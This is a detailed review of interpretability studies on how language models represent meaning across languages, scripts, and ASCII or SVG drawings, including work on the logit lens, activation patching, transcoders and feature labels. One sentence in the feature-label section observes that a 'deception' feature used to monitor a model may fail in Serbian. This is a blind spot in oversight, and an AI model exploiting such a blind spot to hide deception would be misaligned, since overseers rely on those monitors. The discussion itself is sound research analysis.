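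The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and of Aya 23 8B, which its developers designed to support 23 languages. They trained the autoencoders on mostly English text. The Llama autoencoder scored 0.93 on English and 0.81 on Chinese, its lowest score among the nine languages tested, on a standard measure of how well the model still works when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations.

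For each language and grammatical concept, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a sentence contains that concept, such as the past tense. They then estimated which features most influenced each probe and kept the top 32. The lists for different languages had an intersection over union of up to 50%, which for two lists of 32 means about 21 shared features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

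Next, the researchers ablated features and measured the probes' accuracy. In Llama 3, ablating every feature listed for at least two languages reduced average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. Most of the effect therefore came from a small group of features that many languages share, and features shared by only two or three languages added little.

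These ablations show that shared features contain information about tense or gender, but not that Llama uses those features when it generates text, because the effects were measured on a probe, which is not part of the model. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on the model's output.

They also changed features during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept, they picked one multilingual feature by hand, clamped it while the model wrote its translation, and used the probes to check whether the concept had changed, for example from present to past tense. Clamping a single feature was often enough, for instance to produce a masculine pronoun instead of a feminine one, but it often failed for some concepts. These interventions rarely changed concepts other than the intended one.

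Brinkmann and colleagues changed the same feature while the model was writing in different languages. This kind of evidence is missing for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. However, the sentences came from simple templates, and on more natural sentences the intervention sometimes failed or made the output degenerate. The researchers also had to adjust the strength of the intervention for each concept and language, so a feature may not influence the output equally in every language.

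### Changing the language or the word

In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used activation patching, mainly on Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model with 32 layers. Each prompt contained five examples of single-word translations, followed by a new word to translate. In their main illustration, the model has to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in one prompt and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in another.

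They copied the residual-stream vector at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, at one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts like these, the typical result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | What Llama 2 wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

From layer 12 to layer 16, the patch changed the output language but not which word was translated. At those layers, the last token had apparently received information about which language to write in, but not yet about which word to translate.

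To change the word but keep the language, the researchers moved the patch to the word being translated. They replaced the vectors at the end of the French word for "lemon" with those from the German word for "book", from a chosen layer through the last one. Llama 2 then wrote "book" in Chinese. This worked if the patch started by about layer 15. After that, the information about the lemon needed for the translation had already reached the last token.

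Language and meaning can therefore change separately, and two explanations fit all the results so far. Llama 2 might represent the German and French words for "book" with one shared vector for the concept, plus something that marks the language. Or it might have separate German and French vectors for "book" and be able to translate each into Chinese.

### What happens to an average

Dumas and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by averaging. They took the vectors for one concept from five prompts, each with the source word in a different language (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian), and patched the mean into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

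If the representation is shared, the vector for a word is roughly c + l, where c represents the concept and l the language. The mean of five such vectors is

c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅) / 5

If five languages share one direction for "book", the mean of their representations still contains the concept at full strength, along with a blend of the five languages. If each language instead has its own direction for "book", normally present at strength 4, the mean has a strength of only 0.8 along each one, and the later layers may not respond to any of them. Averaging should therefore cause trouble only if the languages have separate representations of the concept.

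Llama 2 gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability with the mean vector across several languages than with the vector from a single language. When the researchers instead averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples, the probability did not rise, so the gain came from mixing languages, not from averaging in general. Mixing languages may help partly because some words are ambiguous. Spanish "muñeca" can mean "doll" or "wrist", but the German, Dutch and Russian words for "doll" do not mean "wrist", so the average favours the meaning "doll".

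However, the average would also work without a shared representation if the later layers could read each language's direction separately and add up the results, since five signals of strength 0.8 would again total 4. Also, one of the five words was already in Chinese, the language of the answer.

Another experiment deals with the second problem. Dumas and colleagues took averages over words from several languages other than English and patched them into a prompt that asked for a definition in English. The model's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it gave for the English word, or slightly closer. The first problem is harder to rule out, but it assumes a much less efficient model. With ten languages, translating from separate representations would take 90 routes, one for each ordered pair, while a shared representation needs only one route into each language.

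Averaging across languages also improved the results in five other models, including Aya 23 8B and the much larger Llama 2 70B. All the words came from a list of 200 things that are easy to draw, such as a book or an ant. The researchers did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

### Reading the middle layers as words

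These experiments suggest that languages share a representation, but they don't show whether it is neutral between languages or is the model's representation of English, reused for other languages. Most of the evidence on this question comes from the logit lens.

A model turns its final vector h into a prediction by multiplying it by a matrix U, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token t a score zₜ, its logit, and the probability of the token is

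P(t) = e^zₜ / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

The logit lens applies the same formula to a vector from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. This is possible because the vectors have the same length in every layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens on three sizes of Llama 2. The model's training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, which still amounted to 2.6 billion Chinese tokens. The researchers needed prompts with one obvious answer that clearly belonged to one language, so they chose Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation. In one task the model translated words such as the French "fleur" (flower) into Chinese, and in another it filled a gap in a Chinese sentence.

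In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then fell, while the Chinese word's probability rose slowly, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. So when Llama 2 translated "fleur" from French to Chinese, the middle layers decoded to "flower", although neither language in the prompt was English. The results for German, French and Russian were consistent with this.

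Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 work in an abstract "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model translates from French to English and then from English to Chinese. Much of what a vector contains in these layers may also not show up in the logit lens, because the concept space is partly at right angles to the directions that stand for output tokens.

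The logit lens can also make a slight preference look strong. Suppose a vector gives "flower" a logit of 6, its Chinese equivalent a logit of 4, and all other tokens logits too low to matter. The probability of "flower" is then e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), or about 88%, although the vector points towards both words. The logit lens can also only return tokens, so it returns the nearest one even if the vector represents no particular word.

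### Nouns in English, articles in French

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four open models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, a broader test than single words with a known answer. For each word, they used the logit lens to check whether its English equivalent had appeared in an earlier layer.

When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not. Across the models, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared in the middle layers several tokens before Llama wrote "kweken", the Dutch verb for it, so the model may sometimes plan a word in English.

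In Mandarin, the proportion of words with an English stage was 71% for Gemma 2 27B, 69% for Mixtral 8x22B, 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and 41% for Aya 23 35B. Aya's training covered the most languages and Gemma's the fewest. In languages such as Dutch, some words are impossible to classify because they have the same spelling in English, as "water" does.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models. For each of 72 words, they computed a separate topic direction in each of five languages, using sentences that contained the word. While the model was writing, they added a topic direction and a direction for the output language, then checked whether the word appeared in a coherent sentence. Directions from English sentences generally worked best, even for output in another language. For instance, English examples worked better than French ones for steering a French sentence towards animals. They argue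 that if the representation were universal, directions from all the languages should have worked about equally well.

Another possible reason is that these models were trained on far more English than any other language, so they may represent the topic of an English sentence more accurately. English examples would then give a less noisy estimate of a direction that all the languages share, and that estimate should steer better. The directions for one concept were in fact fairly similar across languages, though they also contained a language-specific part.

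Schut and colleagues found a similar division when they blended the vectors for one fact in two languages, such as "The capital of Canada is" in English and in Dutch. The blends produced about as many correct answers as the two original vectors. The language of the answer changed, however, and the models tended to answer in English. This result, like those from the averages that Dumas and colleagues tested, suggests that a fact and its language are to some extent separate parts of the vector.

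### Pictures, sounds and sums

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, extends the question beyond language. Wu and colleagues propose that language models learn a shared space in which inputs with similar meanings are close together, whatever their form. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain integrates information from regions that each specialise in one kind of input.

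"The Semantic Hub Hypothesis" shows that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar vectors in a model's intermediate layers, and that the logit lens can decode these vectors into words in the model's dominant training language. It reports similar behaviour in LLaVA, which processes images, and SALMONN, which processes audio. It also shows that steering a model with English changes the output accordingly even when the input is something else, such as an arithmetic expression.

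These results suggest that "translation" is the wrong word. When an English noun appears in the middle layers while a model processes a photograph, the simplest explanation is that the noun is the closest label for what the model has recognised. The same could be true of a French sentence. The labels would be in English because most of the training text was, and a model trained mainly on another language might produce different ones.

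### Training models with less English, or none

Evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku supports both sides. The features behind its answer were multilingual, but their stronger direct links to English words suggest that English is its default output.

English dominated the training data of most of the models discussed so far, so perhaps the other languages share features only because each is linked to English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tests this by changing the training data. Abir Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up from 20% to 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally. They also trained one model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

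They then trained cross-layer transcoders on the models and scored how multilingual each feature was. For each language l, let pₗ be that language's share of the short texts on which the feature is active. The score is

H = −(sum over languages of pₗ log pₗ) / log 5

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. A feature that is equally active in two languages and inactive in the rest scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

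In the 12-layer models, with every mix of languages, the average score was fairly low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Any representation its languages share cannot be English, and none of the four languages was dominant.

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that shared representations are a property of the architecture, which goes further than their evidence. The models they trained had similar designs and at most 178 million parameters, and the only larger model they examined, Llama 3.2 1B, had the same pattern. All the layers in their 4-layer models had similar scores, so depth seems to matter too. The score also measures only when features are active, not what they do.

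As the share of English in the training data grew, the overlap between the other languages' features and those of English rose from 77% to 84%. The dominant language also had fewer of the features that are active on most of a language's tokens and help to select the output language. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer of them because it is the default, which would fit what Lindsey and colleagues saw in Haiku.

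But if languages share so much, why do models still do worse in Arabic or Chinese than in English? To find out, the researchers trained a multilingual model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed. The largest changes were in the last layers, where the model turns shared meanings into words of a particular language. The model may therefore represent the right meaning in the middle layers and still be poor at expressing it. (How the tokenizer splits Arabic words also plays a part.)

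### When a model settles on a language

Qian and Scherrer studied the order in which language and content become available. Besides the multiple-choice questions, they used sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the last token's vector from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

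Patching activations from a translation into English into Gemma 3 4B had almost no effect before layer 15. At about layer 16, the patch switched 68% to 94% of outputs to English, depending on the pair of translation directions. A vector from the translation of an unrelated sentence worked just as well, and so did an average over many sentences. This suggests that the patch at this layer supplied an instruction to write English and nothing measurable about the particular sentence.

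One layer later, the content started to matter. To see this separately from the language, Qian and Scherrer used pairs of runs that both translated into the same language. At layer 17, a vector from the same sentence raised the score of the translation by 1.79 points, while a vector from a different sentence lowered it by 2.35. (The score measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.)

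Most languages other than English took effect only at about layers 22 to 24. They repeated the experiments on two other models and found the same order:

| Model | Number of layers | English | Content | Other target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The one-layer gap between English and content is less clear in Llama, because its output switched gradually over several layers. The evidence for the last stage is also weaker. Gemma switched from Khmer to Chinese in at most 44% of cases, from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in 12%, and between Ukrainian and Russian in 8%.

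Qian and Scherrer call the early signal a default, but the term could mislead. The vectors that switched the output to English came from runs whose prompts asked for English. They show that a usable signal for English exists earlier than one for most other languages, but not that a translation into Chinese first goes through an English stage. The evidence for such a stage comes from the logit lens, and Qian and Scherrer report that their own logit-lens results agree with the order they found by patching.

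The order also seems to depend on the task. In the word translations Dumas and colleagues studied, Llama 2 selected Italian before it had the word to translate, so a language other than English can also come first. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual questions that found the opposite order, content before language.

### What "thinks in English" could mean

The evidence is against the idea that a model literally "thinks in English", translating a French sentence into English, working out a reply in English, and translating the reply back into French. Llama and Aya rarely have an English stage for articles and prepositions, so their middle layers contain scattered English nouns and verbs rather than English sentences. Languages can also share features without English, as they did in a model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without it.

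More plausibly, models trained mostly on English have shared representations that lean towards English. The logit lens often returns an English noun or verb first, though it did so least often in Aya, the model with the most multilingual training. How far the representations lean is uncertain, because the logit lens can exaggerate a small preference and the steering results may partly reflect better measurements in English.

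The links in Haiku, the blended facts and the early English signal in Gemma, Qwen and Llama are also good evidence that these models write in English by default. That default concerns the language of the output and is compatible with fully shared concepts. A model could have a language-neutral concept of a flower and still need an extra signal to write anything other than "flower".

People who worry that a model thinks in English often mean that it will answer a question in Korean with the assumptions of English speakers. Wendler and colleagues give this as a reason for studying whether models think in English, but none of these experiments measures it. A model could use a single concept of breakfast in every language and still associate it more with toast than with rice. Testing for that would require examining the concept's associations as well as which language's word for it is nearest.

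## The same language in different scripts

A French sentence and its English translation differ in words, grammar and often slightly in meaning. If they activate different features, any of these differences could be the reason. Some languages are written in more than one script, which allows a stricter comparison. Serbs write the name of their capital as "Beograd" in Latin letters and "Београд" in Cyrillic, and a simple program can convert a whole Cyrillic text into Latin letters without changing a word. This conversion between scripts is called transliteration.

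The two versions are the same sentence to someone who reads both scripts, but a language model receives almost completely different input. Even letters that look identical, such as the "e" and "o" in "Beograd", have separate codes in each alphabet, so the tokenizer produces different tokens. A feature that is active on both versions must therefore reflect something the model has learned about what the two spellings share.

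Three papers from 2026 applied this test to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and at first their conclusions seem to conflict.

### Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic

In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used 30 short sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for comparison. Karne translated them into Serbian Cyrillic with Google Translate, then used a program to convert the result into Latin script. Karne ran every version through five Gemma 3 models and recorded which features were active at the last token in three or four layers of each model. Each layer's feature dictionary has about 65,000 features.

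Averaged over all models and layers, the intersection over union (IoU) between the two scripts was 0.58 for the same sentence and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. A shared last token, probably a full stop in most cases, doesn't explain the gap, because unrelated sentences share it too.

Changing both the script and the wording gave 0.47. Karne regards this as evidence against memorisation. A model might have seen a sentence in both scripts during training, but it is much less likely to have seen the sentence in one script and this paraphrase in the other.

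On average, a change of script also altered the active features slightly less than a paraphrase in the same script did. That average hides a large difference between models:

| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence, other script | Paraphrase, same script | Unrelated sentence, other script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
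| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, changing the script made more difference than paraphrasing, and the same sentence in the other script scored only 0.08 higher than an unrelated sentence. In the largest model, the gap was 0.44. Each model has its own dictionary, which could explain part of the trend, but the trend is regular across five models.

The earlier study used a small sample of thirty machine-translated sentences. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) repeated the comparison with 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, and added Russian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers accepted 96% of the English ones unchanged but only 71% of the Serbian ones, so the earlier study may have included some awkward Serbian sentences.

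This time Karne examined every layer of Gemma 3 27B, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features, and varied one property at a time:

| What differs between the two texts | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English sentence and English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| All three (English sentence and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |

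Unrelated English and Russian sentences scored 0.13. Script therefore made the least difference of the properties tested. However, Serbian and Russian are closely related, so a more distant pair of languages would probably score below 0.50.

The Cyrillic versions averaged 5.4 tokens longer, but this difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap between scripts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average overlap after a change of script was lower, at 0.48, while the overlap after rewording was between 0.4 and 0.6 depending on the layer. So the finding that script matters less than wording is clearest in the larger Gemma models.

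### Features that track a language

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They studied two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and eleven languages, including Hindi, Russian, Japanese and English. They used standard software to romanise the texts (rewrite them in Latin letters), once with accents and similar marks and once without.

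Verma and colleagues looked only at neurons and SAE features that track a language. To find them, they used an entropy score much like the one Harrasse and colleagues used, and kept those with low scores, which are active mainly in one or a few languages. They made one list from the texts in their usual scripts and another from the romanised texts, then compared the lists.

For most languages, the intersection over union (IoU) of the two lists was below 0.3. The features for romanised Hindi had little in common with those for Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script, and almost nothing in common with those for English. Even removing the accents from romanised text changed the list considerably. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed it much less, with an overlap of about 0.6. Verma and colleagues conclude that these features mostly encode the surface form of a text and that models process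 different scripts in separate subspaces.

### Why the results differ

Most of the conflict probably comes from which features the researchers counted. An SAE feature made a list only if it was active in at least 98% of the sentences in some language. This rule excludes nearly every feature that represents what a sentence is about. A feature for airports, for example, could not qualify because few sentences are about airports. Karne, by contrast, counted every feature active at the last token.

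Both results could hold in the same model. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 features are active on a Serbian sentence in Latin script. Of these, 80 respond to its content and grammar, and 20 mark how the text is written. If switching to Cyrillic replaces all 20 markers and nothing else, 80 features are active on both versions and 120 on at least one, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. The IoU for the markers alone is 0. An overlap like the one in Gemma is therefore compatible with a complete change in the features that track a language.

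Model size explains much less of the disagreement. Overlap between scripts rose with size in both sets of experiments, from 0.50 to 0.65 in Gemma 3 and, for language-tracking units, from about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B to about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. But the results still disagree when the models are about the same size. Karne measured 0.54 in Gemma 3 1B, and 0.48 in a Llama model very similar to the 8B model Verma and colleagues used.

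The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference between the two studies either. Karne found high overlap between scripts through most of Gemma, with a sharp drop near the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, Verma and colleagues found that the overlap for language-tracking neurons rose to only about 0.3 around layer 9, and the overlap for SAE features stayed low throughout. Karne's data show a shared representation in the middle layers, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the features that Verma and colleagues selected barely show it.

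The texts differ as well. Serbian speakers really do use both scripts, whereas software-romanised Japanese is a form that a model rarely encounters. Karne objects that romanisation therefore changes the script and the naturalness of the text at once. Verma and colleagues anticipated a similar worry, that the models might simply not understand romanised text, and tested how well they translated it into English. Their measure compares the meaning of a translation with that of a reference, and higher is better. For Llama 3 8B the scores were:

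| Language | Usual script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 |

This answers the objection well for Russian but not for Japanese, because a model that can barely translate a text may not activate the usual features on it.

Part of the low overlap between the lists may also come from the comparison between languages, and not from any change in how the model processes a given language. Verma and colleagues report a group of English neurons that they identified only when the texts were in their usual scripts, even though romanising English changes essentially nothing. These neurons presumably left the list because the other languages had changed. A neuron that responds to Latin letters looks specific to English when it is compared with Hindi in Devanagari, but not when the Hindi is also in Latin letters.

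Applying both ways of choosing features to the same Serbian sentences would show how much of the disagreement remains. Until then, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of the paper by Verma and colleagues. The features that mark a text as Hindi depend heavily on its script, but this is only weak evidence that the features for the text's meaning do too.

### Do feature labels hold in another script?

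Overlap between whole sets of features doesn't show whether any single feature is reliable. This matters because most people who use SAE features never test them and just look up the label, a short description written by a language model. Someone monitoring a model for deception might rely on a feature labelled "deception" without knowing whether it works in Serbian.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests such labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. Karne took features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and kept those whose labels describe content, such as "airport" or "musical instruments". He then checked how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. This miss rate is a test of sensitivity across languages. The figures are for Gemma 3 27B, with labels written by Claude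 Sonnet:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Karne reports that the features miss Serbian up to four times as often as English. That ratio comes from layer 53, and at layer 16 it is about 1.4. The features miss Serbian at most about twice as often as Russian. The comparison favors English and Russian because Karne selected features that were already active on a version of the sentence in each of those languages. He therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds.

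The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither script was used in the selection. The features show no clear difference between the scripts at layer 16, but at layer 53 they miss Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The words and meaning are identical, so the difference must come from how the model processes the two spellings or from how well the dictionary captures that processing.

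Karne suggests that the miss rates differ because of the amount of training text. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. A 2016 estimate put Serbian web text at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. The miss rates rise as the amount of text falls, but this is only a correlation across four forms of text.

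Larger models had lower miss rates. With labels from Gemini, and at the deepest layer tested in each model, the miss rate for Serbian Cyrillic was 58% in the 1B model, 37% in the 12B model and 30% in the 27B model. However, Cyrillic's relative disadvantage did not shrink, as its miss rate was 1.18, 1.33 and 1.36 times the rate for Latin script in the three models.

It is less clear that these misses are failures of the labels. Karne inspected 60 of them by hand. The label described the feature's top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences that the feature missed. One apparently genuine miss is an "airport" feature that was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence saying that Timbuktu has an airport. By contrast, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed a sentence about negotiators and prisoners'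 demands. That label gives no reason to expect the feature to be active on the sentence in any language, so it doesn't explain why the feature was active in English and Russian.

In such cases the label is too narrow or wrong about part of what activates the feature. That is still a defect, but it has little to do with Serbian. Calculating how often features really miss their labelled concept would also require checking the sentences they did not miss.

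Another limit is that Karne recorded features only at the last token. The "airport" feature might have been active on the Serbian word for airport but inactive by the end of the sentence, which would count as a miss. When he repeated the analysis without removing features whose labels describe spelling or grammar, the script gap was about the same. The results are therefore better evidence about the features than about the wording of their labels. They do show that a label based on a feature's top examples is a poor guide to how reliably the feature responds in a rarer script.

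### Changing the script of the output

Neither of Karne's papers includes an intervention, so they don't show whether the features he found in both scripts affect what a model writes in either. Verma and colleagues did intervene, but on MLP neurons rather than SAE features.

They compared neurons associated with Hindi in both forms and neurons associated with it only in Devanagari. While a model processed Hindi, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average on English text. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is lower when a model finds text easier to predict. A ratio of 1 means no change:

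| Model | Neurons for Hindi in both forms | Neurons for Devanagari Hindi only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.06 | 7.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.23 | 0.68 |

Verma and colleagues found that the model had often switched from Hindi to English, which it predicts more easily, so the ratio of 0.31 does not indicate an improvement. In the Llama models, then, the neurons tied to Devanagari had by far the larger effect, while in Gemma the neurons tied to both forms did.

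The conclusion drawn from this in the paper's main text is that neurons unaffected by a change of script are necessary for generating text, but the summary in its appendix says that they are not causally important. The Llama results fit the appendix better and the Gemma result fits the main text, so the question is open.

Verma and colleagues also silenced the neurons that still counted as language-tracking after the words were shuffled. Llama 3.2 1B then began to mix scripts within single Hindi words. For example, it wrote the first letter of "Lockwood" in Devanagari and the rest in Latin script. Silencing random neurons did not have this effect, so the language-tracking neurons evidently help keep each word in one script.

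Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, showed more directly that a model can change script while the meaning stays mostly the same. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations on 900 Hindi sentences in Devanagari, did the same for the romanised versions, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. When they added this direction at every layer, the model answered a Devanagari question about time management with sensible advice in romanised Hindi. They made a similar direction from Arabic.

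The average of the Hindi and Arabic directions also turned most output in Greek, Cyrillic, Thai and other scripts into Latin letters, although those scripts weren't used to compute it. Reversing the direction had less consistent effects, sometimes shifting Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic script. Gurgurov and colleagues infer that the direction represents a rough distinction between Latin and all other scripts.

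They then used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible. Copying the outputs of five heads, all in layers 20 to 30 of 32, from a run on Devanagari text into a run on romanised text made the model write Devanagari. This worked in 36% of cases when they patched only the first new token, and in every case when they kept patching. Patching fewer heads, or random ones, was not enough. They found no comparable group of heads for the other direction, because many heads each contributed a little towards Latin script.

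Models may also represent words in Latin letters before writing them in another script. *The Latin Substrate* describes Llama 2 13B transliterating the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari. The logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", the pieces of the romanised word "kaduva", in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari characters appeared. *RomanLens* (2025) had earlier looked for such romanised pieces in the last ten layers of models doing other tasks, including translation. However, newer Llama models split Devanagari characters into fragments that are unreadable by themselves, so Latin pieces may stand out partly because they are readable.

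These interventions fit Karne's finding that much of the activity in Gemma stays the same when the script changes. If five late heads can switch the script and leave the answer intact, the model does not have to store the answer's meaning separately for each script. But Gurgurov and colleagues changed the signal for the script, not the features for the content. Nobody in these studies clamped a feature such as "airport" while a model was writing Serbian in each alphabet.

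## Faces and animals drawn in text characters and SVG code

A face drawn with keyboard characters contains no words, but a language model still receives it as a string of tokens. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) looked for features that respond both to such drawings and to ordinary prose about the things they show, then changed some of these features while a model was drawing.

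Their study appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* with a warning that the results are preliminary. It presents individual examples without rates, so it is unknown how often these features fail to respond to an eye or how often steering fails.

### Pictures that arrive as text

ASCII art is the practice of making pictures from letters, punctuation marks and other characters. A simple face might look like this:

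```
  _____
 /     \
| @   @ |
|   ^   |
|  \_/  |
 \_____/
```

*ASCIIBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand pictures made of text characters, describes the characters as visual primitives rather than units of meaning. For example, an "@" represents an eye only because of its place in the drawing.

That place is obvious to a person but not to a language model, which receives a one-dimensional stream of tokens instead of a grid, as *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) points out. In the face above, the nose comes eight characters after the second "@". To work out that it is below and between the eyes, a model has to track positions within each line. Anthropic's researchers had already studied a simpler skill of this kind, deciding where to break a line of text, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025).

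SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format for images, common in icons and web pages. Its code gives the coordinates of each shape. For example, the line `<circle cx="35" cy="40" r="5" fill="black"/>` puts a black dot 35 units from the left edge and 40 from the top. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) uses these explicit coordinates to let models draw as part of their reasoning. A browser turns SVG code into a picture, but a model given only the code does not receive that picture.

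A photograph usually reaches a language model through a vision encoder that has already learned to process images, but a drawing in code doesn't pass through one. Tarng and colleagues also removed every comment and description from their drawings, so that the word for what a drawing shows would be absent. If a feature for eyes is active on the dots of a smiley, it can't be responding to the word "eye".

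The model receives these pictures as text, the reverse of CLIP, whose Spider-Man neuron responded to images of the word "spider". Tarng and colleagues call prose, ASCII art and SVG "text-based modalities", a looser use of "modality" than in comparisons of text with photographs.

### The "eyes" feature

Tarng and colleagues had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, then used a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku to examine the model's features. One feature was active on the eyes in both drawings and on prose about eyes in several languages.

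ASCII art is part of the text that language models learn from, as *ASCIIBench* notes, and the same is surely true of SVG. Haiku has probably come across many smileys with words like "eyes" nearby, so the feature might have been responding to a few characters that often occur in them. The researchers tested this by changing what came before the eyes:

| Input | "Eyes" feature |
|---|---|
| "@" by itself | inactive |
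| two "@"s after an underscore and the slashes of a forehead | active |
| small SVG circles without a face before them | inactive |
| small SVG circles after a large circle for the face | active |
| a full face, with the eyes moved above everything else | inactive |

The feature responds to the same characters when they depict an eye but not when they appear elsewhere, which rules out a simple detector for "@" or the code for a circle. Surprisingly little context is enough, such as the top two lines of the head in ASCII art.

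The last row is explained by the fact that each token in these models can draw information only from earlier tokens. When the eyes come first, the model has no face to relate them to. Moving the eyes can also change the picture, because later shapes in SVG cover earlier ones and a yellow face drawn after the eyes would hide them. This can't explain why the feature was inactive, because the model had not yet received the code for the face at that point.

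The feature also depended on the number of characters in each ASCII line, the colour of the circles and the size of the whole SVG image. Yet in discussing a newer model, Tarng and colleagues describe the features in both models as quite resilient to changes in colour or radius. Both could be true if such changes usually weaken the activation without removing it, but the researchers publish no measurements that would confirm this or rule it out.

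A different method gives similar evidence from another face. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later paper from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that first multiplies the middle-layer vector h by a matrix J:

scores = U × norm(J h)

U is again the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's usual rescaling before applying U. J contains the average effect of small changes at that layer on the final vectors, measured over a thousand texts. The result ranks the words that h tends to make the model write, now or later.

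The documentation for the paper's code, available as codekk's *jacobian-lens*, includes an ASCII face with a "^" for a nose. At the "^", the lens returned "nose" in the middle layers, although the word never appeared in the prompt. This result doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder or on anyone's description of a feature. The code's examples use Alibaba's open Qwen models, so the ability is probably not limited to Claude.

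*Perceptual Gaps* tested ASCII art as a CAPTCHA, a test meant to let people through and keep programs out, and found that the models struggled with it. So neither of the earlier results means that models understand ASCII art well in general.

### A collar that counts as a mouth

Tarng and colleagues next used the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model before its training as an assistant. They gave it a more complicated SVG of a dog and found features for many parts of the body. The features for eyes, nose and mouth were also active on the ASCII face. Several of them overlapped in the code, but each was most active on the code for its own body part.

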